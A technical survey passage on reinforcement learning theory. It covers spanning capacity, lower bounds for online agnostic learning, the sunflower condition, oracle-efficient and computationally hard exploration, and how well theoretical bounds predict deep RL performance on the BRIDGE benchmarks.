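For the class in the top row, the policy that always plays 0 follows a path through 20 contexts. Any other policy in the class leaves this path at most once and plays 0 from then on, so there are at most 21 different endings. Fixed sequences reach all 2^20 leaves of the 2016 tree.

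The thresholds are the surprising case, because they have VC dimension 1 and are among the easiest classes in supervised learning. But an MDP can work like a binary search. At each step the agent sees a number, and its action reveals whether its threshold is above or below that number, which halves the range of possible thresholds. After 20 steps, each of the million policies has taken a different path. Linear policies with only two features include such thresholds. Li points out that the spanning capacity therefore recovers the exponential lower bound that Du and colleagues proved for linear policies.

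In a bandit, a star (the one-good-arm pattern) requires many samples, while a staircase of thresholds may not. The reverse is true in reinforcement learning. For classes whose policies act the same way at every step, Li proves that a star of any size guarantees only that the spanning capacity is at least H + 1, while a long enough staircase guarantees that it is at least 2^H.

Spanning capacity is also the largest value that coverability can take in any MDP. Coverability equals cumulative reachability, and in a deterministic MDP each pair adds 0 or 1 to that sum, so coverability equals the count above. Randomness can't raise coverability above span(Π). Drawing the outcome of every possible action before the episode starts turns a random MDP into a mixture of deterministic ones. A policy's probability of reaching a pair is then the probability of drawing an MDP in which its path contains that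 pair. For each pair, the highest probability that a single policy can achieve across the mixture is at most the average of the highest values achievable in each MDP separately. Summing over pairs shows that coverability is at most the average count across the deterministic MDPs, and each of those counts is at most span(Π).

### With a simulator, spanning capacity decides

With a generative model, Jia and colleagues prove that every finite policy class can be learned from at most on the order of

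H · span(Π) · log(|Π|/δ) / ε²

transitions, and that for every class some environment requires at least on the order of

span(Π) · log(1/δ) / ε².

The two bounds differ by a factor of about H log |Π|. For infinite classes, Li replaces log |Π| in the upper bound with the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two labels, and adds logarithmic factors.

The algorithm adapts the trajectory-tree method that Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced in 1999. It draws a starting context, then one outcome for every action that some policy in Π could take there, and repeats this at each new context down to step H. The learner can run every policy in Π on the resulting small deterministic MDP without further data. A policy's average reward over many such MDPs is an unbiased estimate of its value, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to all policies at once, as in supervised learning.

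With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 4,110 trees are enough for the class in the top row of the table. Each tree has at most 230 context-action pairs, so together they need fewer than a million transitions. The original method, which filled in the whole tree of actions, would need about 8.6 billion transitions.

The lower bound uses the deterministic MDP that attains the spanning capacity. At the critical step, every policy in Π collects its reward at one of span(Π) state-action pairs. Giving one pair a slightly higher expected reward than the others creates a bandit with span(Π) arms, and a simulator does not reduce the number of samples needed to solve it.

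The upper bound requires only a local simulator. If transitions are deterministic, an ordinary online learner can return to earlier contexts by repeating its actions, so the same bounds hold for it.

### Online, it does not

Random transitions take this ability away, and spanning capacity is then no longer enough. Jia and colleagues prove the following for all sufficiently long horizons H. Let ℓ be a whole number from 2 to H, and let ε lie between 2^(−cH), for some constant c, and 1/(100H), with 1/ε^ℓ at most 2^H. Then there is a class of 1/(6ε^ℓ) policies whose spanning capacity is at most of order H^(4ℓ+2), and a family of environments with two actions, such that any learner that gets within ε/16 of the best policy with probability 7/8 needs an average of at least

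min{ 1/(120 ε^ℓ), 2^(H/3 − 3) }

episodes in some environment of the family.

This rules out every polynomial bound. Suppose a proposed bound contains 1/ε to the fifth power. With ℓ = 6, the spanning capacity is at most of order H^26 however small ε is, while the number of episodes grows like 1/ε^6 until it reaches about 2^(H/3). For a long enough horizon, the number of episodes exceeds the proposed bound. The same argument works for any other power, with ℓ chosen larger than that power.

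The hard environment consists of 2^(2H) combination locks, and each episode starts in one of them at random. At every step, a lock has a good context and a bad one, and the learner can't tell which is which on a first visit. In a small fraction of the locks, at least ε/2, following one particular policy π* from the class keeps the agent in the good contexts and leads to a reward of 1 with probability 3/4. Any deviation leads to the bad contexts, where the final reward is a fair coin flip. In all the other locks, the contexts are random and the reward is always a fair coin flip. Following π* therefore adds at least ε/8 to the average reward.

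Opening a lock takes many attempts, but the learner almost never sees the same lock twice. With H = 20 there are about 1.1 trillion locks, so the chance of any repeat in 100,000 episodes is below half a percent. The learner would have to combine evidence from different locks to identify π*, but this evidence is scarce. In each lock, only about an ε fraction of the policies ever plays 1, and each of these has its own sequence of actions. An episode therefore tests roughly one policy in the class, as in the 2016 tree. A learner with a simulator could restart the same lock until it opened.

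Jia and colleagues choose at random which policies are active in which locks and prove that some choice keeps the spanning capacity low, but they give no explicit example.

The right complexity measure can depend on the policy class alone, but which measure is right depends on how the learner may query the environment. With a simulator, it is the spanning capacity. In online learning, the number of episodes needed is not a polynomial function of the spanning capacity, and nobody has found another measure that is both necessary and sufficient.

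Li observes that, because of the lower bound, no algorithm can in general achieve E2D's bound with the logarithm of the number of models replaced by log |Π| and the decision-estimation coefficient unchanged. Low spanning capacity implies low coverability and hence a low coefficient, so such a guarantee would contradict the lower bound.

### The sunflower condition

Some classes with low spanning capacity are also easy to learn online. One example is the class in which each policy plays 1 in a single context and 0 in all others, so it plays 1 at most once per episode. The learner can explore with H + 1 *core* policies. One always plays 0, and each of the other H plays 1 at a different single step, whatever the context. For any sequence of contexts, a random core policy takes the same actions as a given policy in the class with probability at least 1/(H + 1). Reweighting therefore multiplies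 the data requirement by about H, compared with 2^H for fully random actions.

Jia and colleagues generalise this with the *sunflower* condition. A class is a (B, D)-sunflower if there are at most B core policies and each policy π in the class has a *petal*, a set of at most D contexts, such that any stretch of an episode that π could produce either agrees with some core policy throughout or visits the petal after the stretch's first context.

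The example above is an (H + 1, 1)-sunflower, where each policy's petal is the context in which it plays 1. If policies may play 1 in up to ℓ contexts, the class is an (H + 1, ℓ)-sunflower. Every policy class satisfies the condition for some B and D, but B and D may be huge. The petals can be empty if there are K^H core policies, which amounts to playing random actions, while K core policies are enough if the petals contain every context, which amounts to keeping a table.

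The algorithm, POPLER, takes the core and the petals as input and finds a policy within ε of the best in Π after at most on the order of

(1/ε² + H D⁶ span(Π)/ε⁴) · B² log(|Π|/δ)

episodes, up to further logarithmic factors. For each policy it builds a compressed copy of the environment that contains only the start, the end and that policy's petal. Between these points the policy agrees with a core policy, so POPLER can estimate the transition probabilities and rewards by reweighting data from random core policies. The same data serve every policy in Π. The policy's value in the copy equals its value in the real environment.

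POPLER also needs data that start from the petal contexts. It uses the copies built so far to look for a petal context that some policy reaches with estimated probability above ε/(6D). When it finds one, it runs that policy repeatedly and switches to a random core policy on arrival. Each such context adds on the order of ε/D to the cumulative reachability, which can't exceed span(Π), so POPLER collects at most about D·span(Π)/ε datasets. It ignores the remaining petal contexts, because each policy reaches its own too rarely for them to change its value much.

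The guarantee is loose at short horizons. For the one-context class with ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, it improves on random play only when H is about 26 or more.

The sunflower condition isn't sufficient without low spanning capacity. Consider a binary tree in which each policy follows its own path and plays 0 everywhere else. This class satisfies the condition with one core policy and petals of H contexts, but its spanning capacity is 2^H. It is not known whether the condition is necessary. In a thesis, Li proposes that online learning always takes at least B + D episodes, for the best choice of B and D, and reports that this holds for every example in the thesis. Li also asks whether ε^(−O(log span(Π))) episodes are always enough, which would match the form of the lower bound.

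### Other kinds of access

Spanning capacity measures a policy class by its worst environment, and many environments are easier. Jia and colleagues suggested that, with a simulator, the coverability of the actual environment might replace spanning capacity. The lower bound in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* rules this out. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari then studied what further access would help. The table lists their results, and the earlier result they build on, for environments where a distribution with good coverage exists.

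| Where the learner can start | What else holds | Sample-efficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Any context | Policy completeness | No |
| Contexts drawn from a distribution with good coverage | Policy completeness | Yes |
| The same | Π contains an optimal policy | Open |
| The same | Nothing | No |
| The same, and any context already seen | Few hidden states, which the contexts reveal | Yes |

*Policy completeness* is the counterpart of Bellman completeness for policy classes. It requires that for every policy π in Π and every step, Π contains a policy that takes the best action at that step in every context, assuming π is followed afterwards.

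The negative result in the top row uses the 2^H action sequences as the policy class and a lock with one good and one bad hidden state per step. The learner sees only images, and 2^H of the 2^(2H) images at each step belong to the good state. An image that the learner picks for the simulator is therefore almost certainly bad. With H = 20, only about one in a million is good. Although the coverability is 2, counting contexts without actions, any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class within 1/8 of the best needs 2^Ω(H) samples.

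If the learner can start from a distribution with good coverage, it can use Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, a method from 2003. The method works backwards from the last step, choosing at each step the policy with the highest return from those starting points. Under policy completeness, the number of samples it needs is polynomial in the coverage ratio, K, H, 1/ε and log |Π|.

Without completeness, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari make every such learner fail by adding decoy states that the agent can never reach from the real start. The decoys behave like the good states, except that the final reward is reversed. A quarter of the starting points are good states, a quarter are decoys, and half are bad states, where the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct sequence earns 1 from the good states and 0 from the decoys, so it averages ¼ + ½ × ½ = ½. Every other sequence also averages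 ½, so the learner can't use the rewards to identify the correct one. The coverage ratio is only 6, but the learner again needs 2^Ω(H) samples.

A learner that can return to the same image can identify the decoys by trying both last actions and seeing which one gives a reward. It can then work backwards to earlier steps. The positive result in the bottom row uses this idea. The algorithm builds a small MDP from sampled images, and every policy in Π has nearly its true value in this MDP. It doesn't need a class of candidate decoders or value functions, but it does need a stronger kind of coverage, in which the starting distribution covers the outcomes of every transition.

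Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, weaken completeness instead. They assume the policy class is convex and satisfies *variational gradient dominance*, which roughly means that a policy is already near the best in the class if no small shift towards another member improves it much. This condition is strictly weaker than the usual combination of completeness and coverability, but it depends on the environment as well as the policy class. Their assumptions give sample bounds for three policy-learning algorithms.

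Expert feedback can also remove the dependence on spanning capacity. Suppose an expert shows the learner Q* for every action in each context it visits. Jia and colleagues report that if Π contains the optimal policy, a number of episodes polynomial in H, 1/ε and log |Π| is enough. If Π doesn't contain it, the learner may still need on the order of span(Π) episodes, even when some policy in Π has the same value as the optimal one.

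### When the environment has low rank

Low rank in the environment helps a learner given only a policy class much less than one given a value class. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (2021) gives algorithms for low-rank MDPs whose sample size is polynomial in H and K and logarithmic in |Π|, but exponential in the rank. Nearly matching lower bounds show that the exponential dependence is unavoidable. If the learner has a value class that contains Q*, OLIVE's bound for the same environments is quadratic in the rank.

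The rank in the agnostic bound has to count hidden states over the whole horizon. The lock with images has only two hidden states per step, yet online learners need exponentially many episodes to solve it. It has about 2H hidden states in total, so a bound exponential in that total is consistent with the lock's difficulty. For OLIVE, the Bellman rank on this lock would be at most 2, and the obstacle would instead be the exponential capacity of the value class.

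## 2018 to 2026: computation, and whether the measures predict practice

OLIVE and GOLF need few episodes but an infeasible amount of computing time, because they search the whole function class in every round. For a class of functions with a thousand adjustable eight-bit weights, the capacity log N is about 5,500, which is manageable in a sample bound that grows with log N. But the class has N = 2^8,000 members, far too many to check one by one. Supervised learning faces the same difficulty in theory, yet in practice gradient descent usually finds a good fit. Theorists therefore ask whether a reinforcement learner can rely on the kinds of search that already work in supervised learning.

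### Why OLIVE is slow

In *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) made this question precise by allowing three *oracles*, subroutines that each solve one standard optimisation problem over a class. The analysis counts calls to the oracles, regardless of how they work.

- *Cost-sensitive classification* takes a list of contexts, with a cost for every action in each, and returns the policy with the lowest average cost.
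- *Least squares* returns the function that best fits a list of labelled contexts.
- *Linear programming* returns the function with the largest weighted sum of values at given contexts, subject to limits on other such sums.

An algorithm is *oracle-efficient* if it needs only polynomially many basic operations and oracle calls.

OLIVE isn't oracle-efficient unless P = NP. The proof uses MDPs with few states, where all three oracles can run in polynomial time. The classification oracle, for example, adds up each action's losses in each state and picks the action with the smallest total. If OLIVE needed only polynomially many oracle calls, it would run in polynomial time on these small MDPs. But finding OLIVE's next policy is NP-hard on them, even with exact averages in place of estimates. Each of OLIVE's constraints bounds a Bellman error averaged over many states. That error depends on both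 the predicted values and the chosen actions, so OLIVE has to search over the two jointly.

This theorem applies only to OLIVE. Other algorithms learn small MDPs in polynomial time, so the theorem leaves open whether a different algorithm could exploit a low Bellman rank quickly.

Dann and colleagues give such an alternative, called VALOR, for problems with deterministic transitions between at most M hidden states per step, where each context reveals the hidden state. The learner has a class of value functions that contains V* and a separate class of policies that contains an optimal policy.

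Like the 2016 algorithm LSVEE, VALOR searches action sequences depth-first, but it stores a single number for each hidden state it has learned, the state's estimated optimal value. To decide whether a sequence leads somewhere new, it calls the linear programming oracle twice, to find the highest and lowest average values that any function consistent with the stored numbers predicts there. If the two nearly agree, VALOR uses their midpoint and goes no deeper. Since the values of the successors are now fixed numbers, choosing the best action is a classification problem, and the joint search is no longer needed.

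VALOR needs on the order of MH²/ε classification calls, K times as many linear programs, and

M³H⁸K log(N/δ)/ε⁵

episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the product of the sizes of the two classes. With M = 10, K = 2, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, that means around 40,000 classification problems and 80,000 linear programs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The episode bound is about two million times LSVEE's, although a version with different oracles has a better bound than LSVEE. Storing a value for each state depends on being able to return to that state, which random transitions prevent.

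### A problem that is hard for every algorithm

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first computational lower bound for reinforcement learning with linear function classes. A learner can solve the linear Q\*/V\* model with polynomially many episodes, but unless NP = RP (meaning that randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time), no polynomial-time algorithm reliably finds a policy within 1/4 of the best. This holds even with two actions, deterministic transitions and a simulator that the learner can query at any state.

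The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into an MDP. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₄ is false". A solution satisfies every clause, and the proof uses formulas with at most one solution. Each state of the MDP is an assignment of true or false to every variable. In each state that isn't a solution, the agent faces a clause that the assignment violates, and each of its three actions flips one variable in that clause. If a solution exists, it satisfies the clause, so at least one flip moves the assignment closer to the solution.

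The learner earns a large reward for reaching the solution. If it runs out of time first, the chance of a reward is so small that a polynomial-time learner almost certainly never sees one. The optimal value depends on how many variables still differ from the solution. If true and false are written as 1 and −1, this number is linear in the variables and its fixed powers are linear in products of variables, so a polynomial number of features is enough to represent Q* and V* linearly. Kane and colleagues reduce the three actions to two by splitting each choice into two yes-or-no decisions.

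A learner with unlimited computing time needs few queries here. It finds an assignment that satisfies every clause it has seen, then queries the simulator for the results of the three actions in the corresponding state. Either the assignment is the solution, or the results reveal a new clause. With 200 clauses, about 600 queries are enough, but the learner must solve a satisfiability problem in every round.

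Under a stronger hypothesis, that randomised algorithms need exponential time for 3-SAT, the running time must be at least d^(log d / log log d), up to a constant in the exponent, where d is the number of features. This grows faster than any polynomial in d. The result left open whether the true growth is exponential, and *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) addressed this question. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) uses a similar reduction, from an approximate version of 3-SAT, for a model in which the action-value functions of a given set of policies are linear.

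Linear Q\*/V\* problems are a bilinear class and have low Q-type Bellman rank. Low Q-type Bellman rank is therefore enough for learning from few episodes but, unless NP = RP, not for learning in polynomial time. Extra assumptions can make polynomial-time learning possible. For example, deterministic transitions and a suboptimality gap are together enough.

### Linear completeness

Bellman completeness looks more promising because each round of fitted Q-iteration is then an ordinary regression, but exploration is difficult. Exploration bonuses require more than completeness, and GOLF, which avoids them, must choose its optimistic value function through a hard non-convex search, even when the function class is linear.

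*Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm under linear Bellman completeness for any constant number of actions K. Its running time is exponential in K, and it assumes that the weights of the value functions are bounded. For large action sets, the problem was open even with deterministic transitions. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) handles large action sets with deterministic transitions, using an oracle that maximizes a linear function over all contexts and actions.

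*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) replaces this oracle with one that finds the best action in a single given context. With finitely many actions, the learner can try them all. Transitions are deterministic, but starting contexts and rewards may be random.

Their algorithm first finds the directions in feature space that the agent can reach. At each step it picks a direction outside those found so far, rewards movement in that direction, and runs fitted Q-iteration to maximise the reward. With deterministic transitions the labels contain no noise, so least squares recovers the backup exactly wherever earlier data cover the features. This avoids the errors that normally grow from step to step. If the resulting policy leaves the known directions often enough, the algorithm adds a new one, which can happen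 at most d times per step.

To check that it has enough data, the algorithm uses the fact that among n + 1 random vectors in d dimensions, at most d can lie outside the span of the others. The chance that the last vector lies outside the span of the earlier ones is therefore at most d/(n + 1), which is 1% with ten features and 999 earlier samples.

In the second phase, the algorithm estimates only the immediate-reward weights, then plans with these estimates. This avoids estimating the value-function weights, which can be arbitrarily large even when the reward weights are small. The number of episodes and the running time are polynomial in d, H and 1/ε. The second phase alone takes at least on the order of d⁵H³/ε² episodes, or ten billion for d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1. The case of random transitions with many actions remains open.

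### The weakest oracle that works

In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) ask which regression problem a learner must be able to solve. They study block MDPs, where one of a small number S of hidden states generates each context, and an unknown decoder from a known class recovers that state from the context. The learner must find a set of policies that reaches every hidden state about as often as possible.

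A *one-context regression* oracle predicts a label, such as the value of a camera image, whose average depends only on the hidden state of that one context. A *two-context regression* oracle predicts a label whose average depends on the hidden states of two contexts, such as whether one image followed the other or came from an unrelated episode.

Regression on pairs of contexts is enough. The learner trains a predictor to tell real transitions from fake ones, groups the contexts that the predictor treats alike, and rewards itself for reaching each group. The number of episodes and the running time are polynomial in S, K, H and 1/ε if the regression oracle's sample size is polynomial in the accuracy it has to reach.

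The two-context regression oracle is also necessary for exploration, under a mild condition on the decoder class. The proof uses an exploration algorithm to solve two-context regression. For each sample (x₁, x₂, y), it simulates an episode that shows x₁ and treats the agent's action, a number a between 0 and 1, as a guess at y. The next context is x₂ with probability 1 − (a − y)², and otherwise a special "failure" context. A policy that reaches a given hidden state as often as possible must therefore guess y well whenever x₂ belongs to that state. One-context regression then learns which policy to use for each x₂.

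Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi showed in 2024, under a cryptographic assumption, that one-context regression is not enough for ordinary online learning with some decoder classes. It is enough if the learner can reset to contexts it has already seen. The learner can then fix one earlier image and one action, and train a predictor to recognise the images that follow them, so only the new image varies. Resets therefore reduce the computation needed, and also let SimGolf work without completeness.

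The same approach fails for low-rank MDPs. Rohatgi and Foster construct a family in which a linear threshold function of the context gives one of two hidden values. One-context regression takes polynomial time for this class, and exploration takes few samples, but a fast exploration algorithm, even one with resets, would break a standard assumption of lattice-based cryptography. The ratio between two transition probabilities depends only on the hidden states in block MDPs, but it can depend on every detail of the next context in low-rank MDPs. Rohatgi and Foster suggest trying regression oracles for such ratios.

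### Exploration as an objective

Amortila and colleagues turn coverability into something a learner can optimise. For a mixture p of policies, let d_p(x, a) be the probability that it reaches a context-action pair at a given step. Their objective is

Ψ(p) = max over π of E_π[ d_π(x, a) / (d_p(x, a) + ε·d_π(x, a)) ].

If a mixture p has small Ψ, then for any policy π, p visits the pairs that π visits nearly as often as π does, on average. Pairs that p visits less than about ε times as often as π count for at most 1/ε.

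In the two-step environment, suppose p chooses every action at random, and set ε to 0. A policy that goes left and then plays a fixed action reaches one state-action pair with certainty, and p reaches that pair with probability 0.3125, so the ratio is 3.2. For a policy that goes right, the ratio averages 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. No other mixture has a smaller maximum. Coverability at that step was 3.5, and the smallest value of Ψ never exceeds coverability.

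If a function's average squared error under p is e, then its average error under any policy is at most 2√(Ψ·e), plus a term proportional to Ψε. Offline methods such as fitted Q-iteration can therefore learn from data drawn from p, with a number of samples that scales with Ψ. In a known environment, the learner can build the mixture from 1/ε policies, each of which maximises a reward that is high where the earlier ones rarely go. Finding each policy is an ordinary policy-optimisation problem, which existing deep learning methods can attempt. The same objective gives efficient online algorithms when the environment is unknown, if coverability is low.

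Amortila and colleagues argue that Bellman rank and its relatives are too general for efficient computation. They cite the theorem about OLIVE, but it covers only that algorithm. The computational hardness of the linear Q\*/V\* model is better evidence for their view.

### Low-rank MDPs with policy evaluation

In *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare oracles by the number of regressions needed to implement them in a low-rank MDP with unknown features. *Policy evaluation* computes the values of a fixed policy in a learned model. *Planning* finds the best policy in that model, and *constrained planning* finds the best policy across all models consistent with the data, as strictly optimistic algorithms do.

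| Oracle | Regressions in the best known method | Accuracy each must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation | 1 | ε²/H |
| Planning | H | ε²/K^(2H) |
| Constrained planning | H · 2^(d²) | ε²/K^(2H) |

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and a coverage factor. With K = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, known methods require an accuracy of about 10⁻¹⁴ for planning, compared with 0.001 for policy evaluation. A better method for planning may exist.

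Their algorithm needs only a version of policy evaluation that caps the values at each step. In every round, it fits a model by maximum likelihood and adds a bonus for rarely visited feature directions. It then works from the last step back to the first, evaluating the policy so far and choosing the best action. The bound is of order

H⁵d³K² log N_mod/ε²

episodes, where N_mod is the number of models and rewards are up to 1 per step. The previous best bound for such algorithms had d⁴. OLIVE's bound under the same scaling has d² and K, so for d = 10 and K = 4 the new bound is about 40 times larger, apart from the difference in capacity between models and value functions.

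The theorem assumes that the learner knows the reward function and can sample from a distribution that covers the optimal policy's contexts in the learned models. That distribution affects how accurate the regressions must be, but not how many episodes the algorithm needs. The polynomial bounds can still be impractically large. For d = H = 10, K = 4 and ε = 0.1, they give about 160 billion episodes and 700 billion regressions, before the logarithmic factors.

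Huang and colleagues also tried a practical variant on six simulated control tasks, with four random seeds each. On HalfCheetah, a running task, it scored 6,454 with the exploration bonus and 6,152 without, against 4,994 for the standard algorithm SAC. On Ant, it scored 1,910 with the bonus and 2,701 without, against 2,081 for SAC. Scores varied by hundreds between seeds, so the Ant results are weak evidence either way. Neither version is the algorithm in the theorem.

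### Testing bounds on real benchmarks

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested whether theoretical bounds can predict in which environments deep reinforcement learning succeeds or fails. Most bounds depend on quantities that are unknown for real video games, such as the number of states. Laidlaw et al. therefore wrote a program that visits every reachable state and records every transition and reward. The resulting dataset, BRIDGE, contains 155 deterministic MDPs: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of Procgen games and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds. These MDPs have between tens and tens of millions of states, 3 to 18 actions, and horizons of 10 to 200 steps. Some horizons were shortened to keep the tables manageable.

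They then ran two standard deep learning algorithms for five million steps in each environment. PPO adjusts a policy network directly, and DQN fits a network to Q*. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value under the uniformly random policy. PPO solved 77% of these environments but only 29% of the others.

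The *effective horizon* generalises this property. It is defined using an algorithm that, at each time step, tries every sequence of the next k actions in m episodes each, acting randomly after the sequence ends. The algorithm then fixes the first action of the best sequence. It uses H²·K^k·m steps in total, which equals H²·K^(k + log_K m). The effective horizon is the smallest k + log_K m for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

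For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solve this 50-step version in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps.

The table compares five bounds with the number of steps PPO and DQN needed. S is the number of states. The correlations are rank correlations over the environments the algorithm solved. The next column gives the median factor by which the bound was off for PPO, and the last column shows how often a cut-off on the bound correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed.

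| Bound | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Median error factor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, H·K^H/2 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Planning window, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Strategic exploration, S·K·H | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 86% |

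The worst-case bound is barely more accurate than always predicting success, which would be right in 61% of environments. The effective horizon correlates with PPO's results slightly better than DQN's results do (0.77).

It was less consistent at predicting the effect of *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the optimal policy. Over 77 reshaped gridworlds, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning-window bound was worse for PPO, at 0.20, but better for DQN, at 0.70. The other three bounds ignore rewards, so they can't predict any change.

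### Bellman rank was not among them

Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure Bellman rank, witness rank, Bellman-eluder dimension, coverability or the decision-estimation coefficient. Computing the Bellman rank for a neural network class would require a matrix with a row and a column for every network.

For the class of all functions, the Bellman rank of a deterministic MDP with a fixed start is the largest number of states that the agent can reach at any one step. This is because each policy reaches a single state at each step, and a function's Bellman error there can vary freely. Like the bound S·K·H, the Bellman rank counts states and ignores rewards, so it would probably also rank these environments poorly. A smaller function class could have a lower Bellman rank.

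Three environments from earlier sections show how differently the two measures behave. All have two actions and a horizon of 20, and here the rewards are noiseless.

| Environment | Bellman rank | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with one rewarding leaf | 524,288 | about 20 |
| Tree that pays 1/20 for each correct action | 524,288 | 1 |
| Visible combination lock | at most 22 | about 20 |

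In the second tree, one random episode after each action is enough to identify the correct one, since a correct action always earns at least 1/20 and a wrong one earns nothing. PPO and DQN explore mostly at random, so they would probably fail on the lock, which would not contradict OLIVE's guarantee.

Benchmark results can't refute worst-case theorems, so OLIVE's upper bound and the lower bound for the tree would both remain true whether every Atari game turned out to be easy or to have an enormous Bellman rank. Tests like these can show how often a condition holds in environments that nobody built to satisfy it, and how far a bound overstates the number of samples needed there, but they can't show that a learner will succeed in the next environment. Benchmarks are also a biased sample of environments, since people chose them partly because they expected learning algorithms to make progress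 on them.

BRIDGE also doesn't require generalisation, the problem that function classes are meant to solve. Its transitions are deterministic and its starting state is fixed, so a learner can succeed by memorising one sequence of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the effective horizon doesn't capture generalisation, though it still predicts performance well. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to random transitions, where memorising one sequence is no longer enough.
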